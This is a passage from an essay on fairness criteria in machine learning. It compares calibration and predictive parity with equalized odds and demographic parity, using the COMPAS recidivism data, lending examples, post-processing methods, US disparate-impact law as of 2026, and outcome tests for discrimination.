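Liu and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. Adult contains 14 features of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other dataset contains seven features of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict who reoffends within two years. They trained logistic regression, a simple standard model, on 80% of the data with no fairness constraint. On Adult, they split the model's scores into ten ranges and compared the groups' rates of positive outcomes within each range.

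With all features included, the Adult scores were calibrated by both gender and race. When the researchers withheld the group attribute, calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every range. The results were similar for groups defined by age, education, type of employer and working hours, and for combinations of race and gender, with the intervals overlapping in all or most ranges.

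Overlapping intervals are a lenient test, because small groups have wide intervals that can hide a real difference. The experiments on training size are more persuasive, since they measure the gap directly. The loss and the sufficiency gap moved together, as one would expect from the theorem. Both fell on Adult as the number of training examples grew, with the gap for race approaching zero, and both rose again when the researchers removed features or restricted the model's weights more tightly.

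The Broward results were noisier because the dataset is about a sixth of the size. The sufficiency gap for race shrank with more data, while the gap for gender stayed at about 0.03.

Liu and colleagues measure departures from equalized odds with a separation gap, which compares the average score of a group's members who have a given outcome with the average score of everyone who has that outcome. More data did not reduce this gap on the Adult dataset, however, and for race in the Broward County data it settled at about 0.05.

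A second theorem explains why. For f\*, the separation gap is at least C × Q, where Q is the average distance between each group's base rate and the overall base rate, and C is the share of the variance in outcomes that even f\* cannot predict. In the income example, the overall base rate is 35%, so Q is 0.15. C is 0.80, so the gap must be at least 0.12, which is its actual value. Since more data moves a trained score towards f\*, it cannot remove a gap that f\* has. The same holds for demographic parity when base rates differ.

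### How well current models are calibrated by group

More recent work mostly supports the claim about ordinary training, with exceptions where the conditions fail. *Classification* uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any correction, the model's scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

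*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* reports a broader test on tables, images and text, with models ranging from decision trees to a language model with 90 million parameters. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated across many overlapping groups too. An additional correction could still help large vision and language models, and models with poor overall calibration. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites evidence that on some benchmarks, ordinary calibration gives better results across groups than setting data aside for a separate correction by group.

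Pfohl and colleagues used the same kind of census data to predict income and enrolment in public health insurance, and compared racial and ethnic groups. Miscalibration appeared minor on both tasks. But when the model lacked the group attribute, they found violations of sufficiency for nearly every group on the insurance task, and for the group labelled "Other" on the income task. Adding the attribute as a feature did not fix the income scores for the "Other" group, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the group made up too little of the data for the shared model to fit it well.

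Removing group information can harm calibration far more than ordinary training does. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) measures calibration with a slope that equals 1 when a group's scores are spread out by the right amount, and approaches 0 when differences in scores barely correspond to differences in outcomes. After ordinary training, the slope for the group with the lower base rate was 0.96 on the Adult dataset and 0.98 on the Dutch dataset. A method that made the model's internal representations similar across groups reduced these slopes to 0.06 and 0.51. The test data had different base rates from the training data, so the average score was wrong even after ordinary training, but the slopes from ordinary training stayed close to 1.

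Evidence from actual lending is less favourable. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census data to study differences in access to credit. The score it examined is VantageScore 4.0, a product of the three major American credit bureaus, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*. An earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* reported that differences in scores between groups understate the differences in missed payments. People from groups with lower average scores, including Black Americans, are therefore more likely to fall behind than others with the same score. Tests based on other definitions of bias indicated bias in the opposite direction.

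This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees little when a model lacks the group attribute and the features cannot substitute for it. But it shows that a widely sold score can fail to be calibrated within each group. Older American credit scores, from 2003, did better. *Classification* reports that at each score, repayment was reasonably similar across four racial and ethnic groups.

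### Repairing the gap that remains

When training leaves a gap, the bank can use per-group calibration, which corrects the finished model's scores separately for each group. The bank computes these corrections from the known outcomes of past borrowers who were not in the training data.

The simplest method is binning. The bank sorts the members of one group into bins by score, calculates the share of each bin that repaid, and makes this share the new score for everyone in the bin. It then does the same for the other group.

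Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits a smooth curve instead:

logit(new score) = α × logit(old score) + β

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The bank chooses the α and β that best fit the outcomes in one group, and then a separate pair for the other group. Changing β moves all of a group's scores up or down, while changing α spreads them out or pulls them together. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, includes this correction for each group of patients.

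Suppose the bank has 100 past borrowers from each group at each of four scores. The model has scored all of group 1 too low and all of group 2 too high. With invented outcomes, the two methods give:

| Old score | Group 1, binning | Group 1, Platt | Group 2, binning | Group 2, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
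| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The binning columns show the shares that repaid. For Platt scaling, the best fit has α = 0.99 and β = 0.31 in group 1, and α = 0.97 and β = −0.83 in group 2. The curve misses one repayment rate in group 2 by six points because a curve with only two parameters cannot fit every irregularity in the data, but it is also less likely to fit irregularities that are due to chance.

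Platt scaling keeps the ranking of people within each group as long as α is positive. Binning can change the ranking, for example if a higher bin contains a larger share of defaulters than a lower one. Isotonic regression, a third common method, allows steps of any size but never ranks a person below someone who had a lower old score.

The bank can make these corrections without losing accuracy. Replacing a bin's score with its true repayment rate lowers the average squared loss in that bin by the square of the change. For the borrowers in group 2 who scored 0.40, the reduction is 0.2² = 0.04. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 that correcting for many overlapping groups can also reduce squared loss, although it makes the model more complex.

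The calibration method still has to suit the scores. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) tests a model that uses census data to predict whether people have a laptop, and compares ways of correcting its scores for everyone together. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error across groups from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling raised it to 0.41. Platt scaling also made calibration much worse over the whole population, so the problem was not confined to particular groups. A bank would notice a failure this large if it checked the corrected scores on new data.

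### Why an easy criterion attracts less research

If ordinary training nearly satisfies a criterion, a new method has little room to improve on it. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training leaves a large demographic parity gap, so a method that reduces it can show a large improvement. The gap in sufficiency is small from the start, which makes real improvement hard to distinguish from noise.

Predictive parity also presents less of a tradeoff to study. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe it as a possible by-product of unconstrained learning and see no conflict in principle between the two. They use "predictive parity" in its broad sense, which includes equal false omission rates. They add that criteria incompatible with predictive parity must trade off against accuracy. Much of the research on demographic parity and equalized odds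 concerns how to minimize that tradeoff.

The standard advice to practitioners can make calibrating each group seem like enough. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) presents calibration across protected groups as the technique for satisfying sufficiency, but it warns that calibrated scores can still discriminate.

In one respect, this explanation fits the research better than mathematical difficulty does. Researchers who study calibration have often turned to harder versions of it, such as multicalibration, as one would expect if they considered the case of two or three known groups settled. This evidence is indirect, because none of it comes from asking researchers why they chose one criterion over another.

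Even if the explanation is correct, it does not show that researchers were right to move on. The theorem, the experiments and the correction methods all support the claim that group-calibrated scores are easy to obtain, but they do not show that predictive parity needs no study, because the problem also includes the decisions people make with those scores and the effects on the people scored. For example, a bank that gave all applicants their group's base rate as a score would have group-calibrated scores but would treat every member of a group alike. Liu and colleagues themselves conclude that group calibration cannot resolve concerns about f\* itself. Whether a criterion that holds by default offers any moral protection is a separate question.

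To get from the first claim to the second, one has to assume that:

- calibrated scores lead to decisions with equal predictive value once the bank applies a cut-off;
- if they do not, the bank can equalise predictive value without imposing serious costs on applicants, including within-group unfairness;
- the bank knows each applicant's group and may use it, or has features that reveal it;
- the model is flexible enough to capture how features relate to repayment in every group;
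- each group has enough past borrowers for the bank to train the model, correct its scores and check the result;
- future applicants resemble past borrowers, including in how their features relate to repayment;
- the recorded outcomes are correct, or at least contain no errors that differ between groups.

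## The view that law, public controversy and moral aims set the agenda

Researchers choose problems partly because they want to prevent particular harms. People who think a decision-maker has wronged them usually complain about who was selected or who suffered from the mistakes. Decision-makers tend to bring up predictive parity later, in their reply. Researchers who took their problems from the complaints would therefore have had more reason to work on demographic parity and equalized odds.

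### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a set of scores that the company Northpointe sells to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that American courts use such scores to help set bond amounts and decide who goes free, and it accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters reached that conclusion.

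The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial. Dropping those with less than two years of records left 7,214. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for minor offenses such as traffic tickets. A positive prediction is therefore bad for the defendant, unlike in lending when a positive prediction means an approved loan.

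| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

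Northpointe replied that its scores were calibrated by race and that the gap in false positive rates resulted from this, as Liu and colleagues recount. For the yes-or-no label, the matching claim is that predictive values were equal. ProPublica's own figures come close to supporting that claim, since the higher-risk label was right for 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received it. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed the charge of bias in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Lowenkamp, who worked for the office that administers the federal courts, had recently studied about 34,000 federal offenders with Jennifer Skeem. They had concluded that bias did not explain Black offenders' higher average risk scores.

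Both sides' calculations were correct. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and Chouldechova's identity splits that ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates (51% and 39%) contributes a factor of 1.63, and the difference in true positive rates (72% and 52%) contributes 1.38. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants contributes 0.85, which narrows the gap a little.

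The remaining disagreement was about whether error rates, cited in the complaint, or predictive values, cited in the defence, were the rates that mattered. Researchers who sympathised with the complaint had an obvious project, to build a score with equal error rates. Those who sided with the defence had no such project, because Northpointe maintained that its product already had equal predictive values.

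The defence also relied on predictive values, which were less reliable than the error rates in ProPublica's analysis. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in the two-year data. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates hardly change, because each is calculated among only reoffenders or only non-reoffenders, but predictive values depend on the proportion of reoffenders. If the error rates for all defendants stay the same, the correction lowers the PPV of the higher-risk label from 61% to about 52%.

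### An older dispute about tests

Educational testing had produced the same conflict about fifty years earlier. Cleary's 1968 criterion requires a test score to predict the same performance whatever the person's group. Richard Darlington compared it with other criteria in 1971. Liu and colleagues cite Darlington's work as among the first to describe the trade-offs. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) cite it in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* for the definition of demographic parity.

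Correlations show the conflict in a few lines. Let T be the test score, Y later performance and G the group, and let r stand for the correlation between two of them. If all the relationships are linear, each criterion requires a different correlation between group and score:

- Cleary's criterion: r(G,T) = r(G,Y) / r(T,Y)
- equalized odds, in a linear version: r(G,T) = r(G,Y) × r(T,Y)
- demographic parity: r(G,T) = 0

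Suppose performance has a correlation of 0.5 with test score and 0.2 with group membership. The correlation between group and score must then be 0.4 under Cleary's criterion, 0.1 under equalized odds and zero under demographic parity. Cleary's criterion requires the widest gap in scores, and that gap grows if the test predicts less well. Cleary's criterion and equalized odds agree only if the groups perform equally or the test predicts perfectly, which are also the exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' 2016 theorem.

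In testing, the predictive criterion was the influential one, so researchers who care about group fairness do not inevitably neglect it. In hiring disputes, however, it was used much as it was in the COMPAS dispute, to answer an accusation of unfairness. *Questions that must be answered to defend against a charge*, an undated teaching chart from the University of Oklahoma, shows how an employer can respond when accused, on the basis of unequal selection rates, of using a hiring test that excludes one group. The employer answers that the test is related to the job and is fair by Cleary's standard.

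### How closely the four-fifths rule resembles demographic parity

That division of roles follows American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers disparate impact, where a practice that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group. Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

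In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If the bank's approval rates of 37.5% and 15% were hiring rates, the second would be 40% of the first, well below the 80% threshold. Raising the second rate to 30% would satisfy the rule, but exact demographic parity would require 37.5%.

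Apart from this tolerance, the calculation is the same as demographic parity expressed as a ratio. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) also uses the calculation to assess adverse impact when employers select people using artificial intelligence.

The resemblance is limited to the start of a legal case. Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out three steps:

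1. The complainant shows that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

An employer can therefore hire at very unequal rates and still win at the second step, which demographic parity lacks. The second step is not equivalent to predictive parity either, because a test can be closely related to performance in both groups and still have a PPV of 80% in one and 60% in the other.

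Removing a disparity can also be unlawful. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outscored others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The Trump administration has largely abandoned the disparate-impact doctrine in federal enforcement. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that an April 2025 executive order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes.

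Other agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department announced a similar repeal in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up bringing disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

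On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and issued an opinion declaring the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It reasoned that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office treats disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Under the opinion, aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job related unless they have no plausible connection to the job, so employers would nearly always win at the second step. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) notes that the Justice Department tied the opinion to the 2025 executive order.

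The Justice Department's opinion does not bind Congress or the courts. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law.

The EEOC may soon stop supporting the four-fifths rule. In October 2026, the agency sent its plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review, writing before any final rule had appeared, adds that the withdrawal would not change how other agencies use the guidelines.

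The Supreme Court has also moved towards requiring signs of intent. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel applied that reasoning to employment.

On October 19, the Supreme Court took up a dispute about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that parents accuse the school district of designing its policy to disadvantage Asian American children. The original court dismissed the case because these children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored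 By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment law. A comparison much like demographic parity has so far helped the school district defend its policy, so comparing selection rates does not always help those who allege discrimination.

### Why a criterion that usually holds may seem useless

The moral explanation for why predictive parity is studied less does not depend on any country's law. If ordinary training nearly satisfies group calibration, group calibration gives almost no grounds for objecting to the resulting models. Someone who worries that such models reproduce existing injustice needs a criterion that they can fail. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration should reassure only people who would already accept a model trained for the same task with no fairness constraint.

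The argument is a strong reason not to treat calibration as sufficient for fairness. It is a weaker reason to ignore calibration, because a requirement can be important even if most models meet it. Calibration also fails in practice, as the American credit data in the previous section showed.

A bank can satisfy group calibration and still discriminate. Suppose most applicants from group 2 live in one district. Half of the applicants there have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 50% chance, but the bank gives them all a score of 0.7. It scores everyone else individually and approves scores of 0.75 or more, so it rejects everyone in the district, including those with a 90% chance of repaying.

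| | Applicants | True chance of repaying | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 90% | 0.9 | Approved |
| Group 1 | 100 | 50% | 0.5 | Refused |
| Group 2, in the district | 100 | 90% | 0.7 | Refused |
| Group 2, in the district | 100 | 50% | 0.7 | Refused |
| Group 2, elsewhere | 20 | 90% | 0.9 | Approved |

The scores are calibrated within each group, because 140 of the 200 people in the district, exactly 70%, would repay. Predictive parity also holds, with a PPV of 90% in both groups. Yet the bank refuses 100 people in the district who are as creditworthy as everyone it approves in group 1.

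The problem is visible under other criteria. The bank approves 50% of group 1 and 9% of group 2, and its true positive rates are 64% and 11%. The broad version of predictive parity also fails, since 50% of the people refused in group 1 would repay, compared with 70% in group 2. However, the bank could not discover this from its own lending records.

A bank could do this deliberately by ignoring what it knows about people in the district. It could also do it unintentionally if it had collected only these applicants' addresses. In that case, 0.7 would be the most accurate score available for them, and ordinary training would tend to produce it. Better information would solve the problem, but group calibration does not require the bank to collect it.

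### What equal predictive value protects

People who value predictive parity can reply that a decision or label should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS contains an example about sex rather than race. Of the women rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. An official who reads the label the same way for everyone will overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

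Equalising error rates by race would create a similar problem. Suppose COMPAS were adjusted so that both groups had the error rates found for all defendants in ProPublica's data. Because the base rates differ, the higher-risk label would be right for about 67% of the Black defendants who received it and 56% of the white defendants who did. A judge who knew this would have a reason to consider race when reading the label.

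Reliability also matters to whoever acts on the prediction. If a lender's approved loans default twice as often in one group, the lender loses money on that group and may stop lending to it, and the borrowers who default are worse off too. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further, arguing that group calibration is the only standard statistical criterion that fairness could require.

Ordinary training may usually equalize predictive value across groups, but enforcing another criterion can undo this, so the reply gives a good reason to check it. But the reply mostly concerns the interests of the people who use predictions. A defendant whom COMPAS labelled higher risk but who would not have reoffended gains little from knowing that the label is equally reliable for other people.

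### A causal account of when each criterion fits

Plečko and Bareinboim, who use "predictive parity" to mean sufficiency, argue that the choice between it and demographic parity should depend on why outcomes differ between groups. They distinguish three routes by which group membership can be connected with an outcome:

- a direct route;
- an indirect route through things that membership influences, such as education;
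- a spurious route through things that vary with membership without being caused by it, such as age.

For each route, someone must decide whether the decision-maker may rely on it. Plečko and Bareinboim call this a question of business necessity, after the legal defence. Along a forbidden route, group membership must have no effect on the prediction. Along a permitted route, its effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the real outcome. Earlier causal work imposed the first rule but did not constrain permitted routes. Forbidding every route leads to demographic parity, permitting every route leads to predictive parity, and permitting only some leads to intermediate positions.

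They apply the method to the Broward County data and suppose that a court permits only differences due to age and sex. In percentage points, the three routes contribute the following to the gap between non-white and white defendants:

| Route | Actual reoffending | COMPAS | Their adjusted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect, through criminal record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
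| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 | 2.3 |

COMPAS fails on the first two routes, where its figures should be zero. It passes on the third, because 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2. The adjusted predictor passes on all three but is less well calibrated than COMPAS. When Plečko and Bareinboim allowed both the indirect and spurious routes, their predictions were more accurate and came closest to predictive parity, but had the largest demographic gap. Forbidding both routes had the opposite effect.

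COMPAS uses defendants' answers to a questionnaire, while the causal model includes only age, sex, prior offences, juvenile offences and the degree of the charge. So some of the apparent 6-point direct effect of race may come from those answers.

The framework is useful because it turns a choice between two formulas into specific questions, such as whether a court may hold a person's criminal record against them if biased policing contributed to it. Plečko and Bareinboim leave those questions to law and social consensus, and describe the choice in their own example as arbitrary. American law is now a poor guide, because the Office of Legal Counsel would permit almost any plausibly job-related practice, while the EEOC's guidelines require an employer to validate any practice that has an adverse impact.

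### How far these factors explain the research

The best evidence for this view is that researchers measure equal opportunity much more often than equal false positive rates, a pattern that mathematics could not explain. In hiring or lending, equal opportunity concerns qualified people who are turned away, whereas equal false positive rates concern unqualified people who are accepted. The qualified people have the more obvious grievance. ProPublica's main finding concerns people with a similar grievance. A positive prediction is the harmful one in COMPAS, so its false positives are people who deserved the better label and did not get it.

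The evidence that law influenced the choice of metric is more ambiguous. ProPublica's complaint was about error rates, so it cannot explain why demographic parity is the most common metric. Employment law could explain it, but the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, and researchers more often measure demographic parity as a difference. Demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to work with, so it would be about as popular if the law had played no part.

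The COMPAS dispute also encouraged work on at least one predictive criterion. Liu and colleagues write that calibration became a widely discussed fairness criterion largely because of the dispute, and that new algorithms for enforcing it followed. This fits the distinction between scores and decisions, because Northpointe's defence drew attention to calibrated scores but gave people little reason to equalise the predictive value of decisions.

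The available data may also have influenced which criteria researchers studied. Chouldechova, Liu and colleagues, and Plečko and Bareinboim all used the Broward County records that ProPublica published. In those records, the gap between Black and white defendants is 24 percentage points in the share labelled higher risk and 21 points in false positive rates, but only 4 points in PPV. A researcher looking for a large disparity to reduce would not have chosen predictive parity.

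The American retreat from disparate-impact enforcement may eventually help show whether law or convenience has had more influence on what researchers study. If law has been an important influence, American researchers should turn away from demographic parity faster than researchers elsewhere over the next few years, whereas the retreat should make little difference if convenience has mattered more.

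## Whether calibrated scores give equal predictive value after a cut-off

Calibrating each group is often not enough for predictive parity, because even perfectly calibrated scores can lead to decisions with different predictive value in each group.

### An example with 200 people in each group

Suppose a bank scores 200 applicants from each of two new groups, A and B, and approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. The scores are perfectly calibrated within each group.

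| Score | Group A: applicants | Would repay | Group B: applicants | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 9 | Approved |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 90 | 54 | Approved |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 | Refused |

The bank approves 100 people in each group. In group A 75 of them would repay, but in group B only 63 would, so the PPVs are 75% and 63%. FOR is 20% in both groups, because everyone the bank refuses has a score of 0.2.

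A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of repayment in both groups, and a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance. The PPVs differ because PPV is an average over everyone above the cut-off. For group-calibrated scores,

PPV = Σ s × n(s) / Σ n(s)

where n(s) is the number of people in the group who score s, and both sums cover only the scores at or above the cut-off. Half of the approved applicants in group A score 0.9, compared with a tenth of those in group B:

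- Group A: (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.75
- Group B: (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.63

Calibration determines what share of people with a given score will repay, but not how many people in each group have that score. Garg and colleagues derive the same formula for continuous scores. In their example, calibrated scores give PPVs of 67% and 58%, even though the lender approves 60 of 100 people in each group.

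A better model would not necessarily close the gap in PPV between groups. Benger and Ligett point out that the gap can appear even if every score is the person's true probability of the outcome. Ordinary training moves scores towards those probabilities, so it can remove miscalibration and still leave the PPVs unequal.

The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. If the bank approved only people who scored 0.9, PPV would be 90% in both groups, but FOR would be 33% in group A and 39% in group B. If it approved everyone, each group's PPV would equal its base rate, 47.5% in group A and 41.5% in group B. So group-calibrated scores cannot produce predictive parity at every cut-off when base rates differ.

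### When the gap disappears

With group-calibrated scores, PPV is equal whenever the approved members of each group have the same average score. This can happen in several ways:

- **The mix of scores above the cut-off is the same in both groups.** The bank in the earlier sections approved twice as many people at 0.9 as at 0.6 in each group, which is why both PPVs were 80%. The number of people approved can differ.
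- **Only one score lies above the cut-off.** If there is also only one score below it, FOR is equal too.
- **Prediction is perfect.** Everyone the bank approves then has a score of 1.
- **Different mixes happen to have the same average.** A group whose approved applicants all scored 0.75 would match group A.

Equal base rates are not enough, because two groups can have the same average score overall but different averages above the cut-off.

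A high cut-off limits the gap between the groups' PPVs. Everyone the bank approves has a score between the cut-off and 1, so the PPVs can differ by at most 1 minus the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 allows a gap of up to 50 percentage points, while a cut-off of 0.9 allows at most 10. Large gaps also occur in real data. In one set of credit data, the PPVs are 0.91 and 0.79.

### Why the other two criteria survive a cut-off

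By contrast, if a score satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds, so do the decisions made by applying a cut-off to it. Under demographic parity, for example, the score has the same distribution in both groups, so the same share of each group lies above any cut-off and is approved.

If a score satisfies equalized odds, repayers have the same distribution of scores in each group, and so do defaulters. If 80% of the repayers in each group score at least 0.5, a cut-off at 0.5 gives both groups a true positive rate of 80%. The false positive rates are equal for the same reason. Benger and Ligett note that any rule based only on the score preserves both criteria.

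Sufficiency requires people with the same score to repay at the same rate in both groups, but it allows the scores to be distributed differently in each group. A cut-off puts people with different scores into one category, so someone who knows only that the bank approved an applicant cannot tell whether the score was 0.9 or 0.6. The chance that it was 0.9 is 50% in group A and 10% in group B, so knowing the applicant's group helps predict repayment. The approval decision therefore violates sufficiency even though the scores satisfy it.

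Equal average scores do not guarantee demographic parity or equalized odds after a cut-off. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of another group scores 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The averages match, but a cut-off of 0.6 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. For the same reason, the conditions on average scores in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem do not guarantee equal error rates after a cut-off.

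### How researchers came to confuse the two properties

Chouldechova correctly wrote in 2017 that "well-calibrated scores can fail to satisfy predictive parity at a given threshold". Garg and colleagues quoted this in 2020, but wrote that there was still confusion in the literature about how calibration relates to predictive parity. They set out the formula and their example to clear it up.

In 2022, Baumann and colleagues pointed out that statements by Liu and colleagues and in the textbook by Barocas and colleagues seemed to contradict Chouldechova. Those statements described scores, whereas Baumann and colleagues, like many others, define sufficiency for decisions. A reader who combines the result about scores with the definition for decisions will wrongly conclude that ordinary training equalises predictive values.

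The COMPAS dispute probably made calibration and predictive parity harder to tell apart. Both held approximately in the Broward County data, so neither side had much reason to ask whether one implied the other.

### The same problem in tests for discrimination

Economists studied a version of this problem long before fair machine learning existed. Gary Becker, in work published in 1957 and 1993, proposed what is now called the outcome test for discrimination. It compares how often decisions succeed in each group, which for loans means comparing PPVs. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, for example, the lender may be approving only very safe minority applicants. The test is still one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024).

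The outcome test can give the wrong answer because it measures the average outcome for everyone above the cut-off, while a double standard affects the marginal person, who only just reaches it. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality, and the legal scholar Ian Ayres gave the first detailed account of it in 2002. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Officers find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test indicates bias against Black drivers even though officers apply the same 10% threshold to everyone.

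The test can even indicate bias against the wrong group. In another of their examples, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit a cut-off of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which is bias against red drivers. If risk is spread differently among blue drivers, the same figures fit equally well with a blue cut-off of 25%, which is bias against blue drivers.

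Simoiu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that estimates the cut-offs themselves, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In Raleigh, 16% of searches of Black drivers found contraband, compared with 13% of searches of white drivers. Under an outcome test, these rates would indicate police bias against white drivers. But the model estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, and white drivers only when it was at least 9%, which indicates bias against Black drivers.

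Nobody can observe these cut-offs directly, and the estimates depend on assumptions about how risk is distributed among drivers. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be sure which test is right about Raleigh, but they offer a plausible explanation for why the tests disagree. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed about half the time, so they raise the average success rate without affecting the cut-off.

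Predictive parity is an unreliable test for a double standard, because PPVs can be equal when a bank uses different cut-offs for each group and unequal when it uses the same one. This is less of a problem when the bank uses an algorithm, because an auditor can look up the cut-offs. In the 200-person example, the bank uses a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, so different cut-offs cannot explain the difference in PPV.

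### People with coins in two rooms

Someone who accepts all of this can still argue that calibration is what matters, and that a difference in PPV under a common cut-off is not unfair. Hedden (2021) supports this view with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

Each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

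| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
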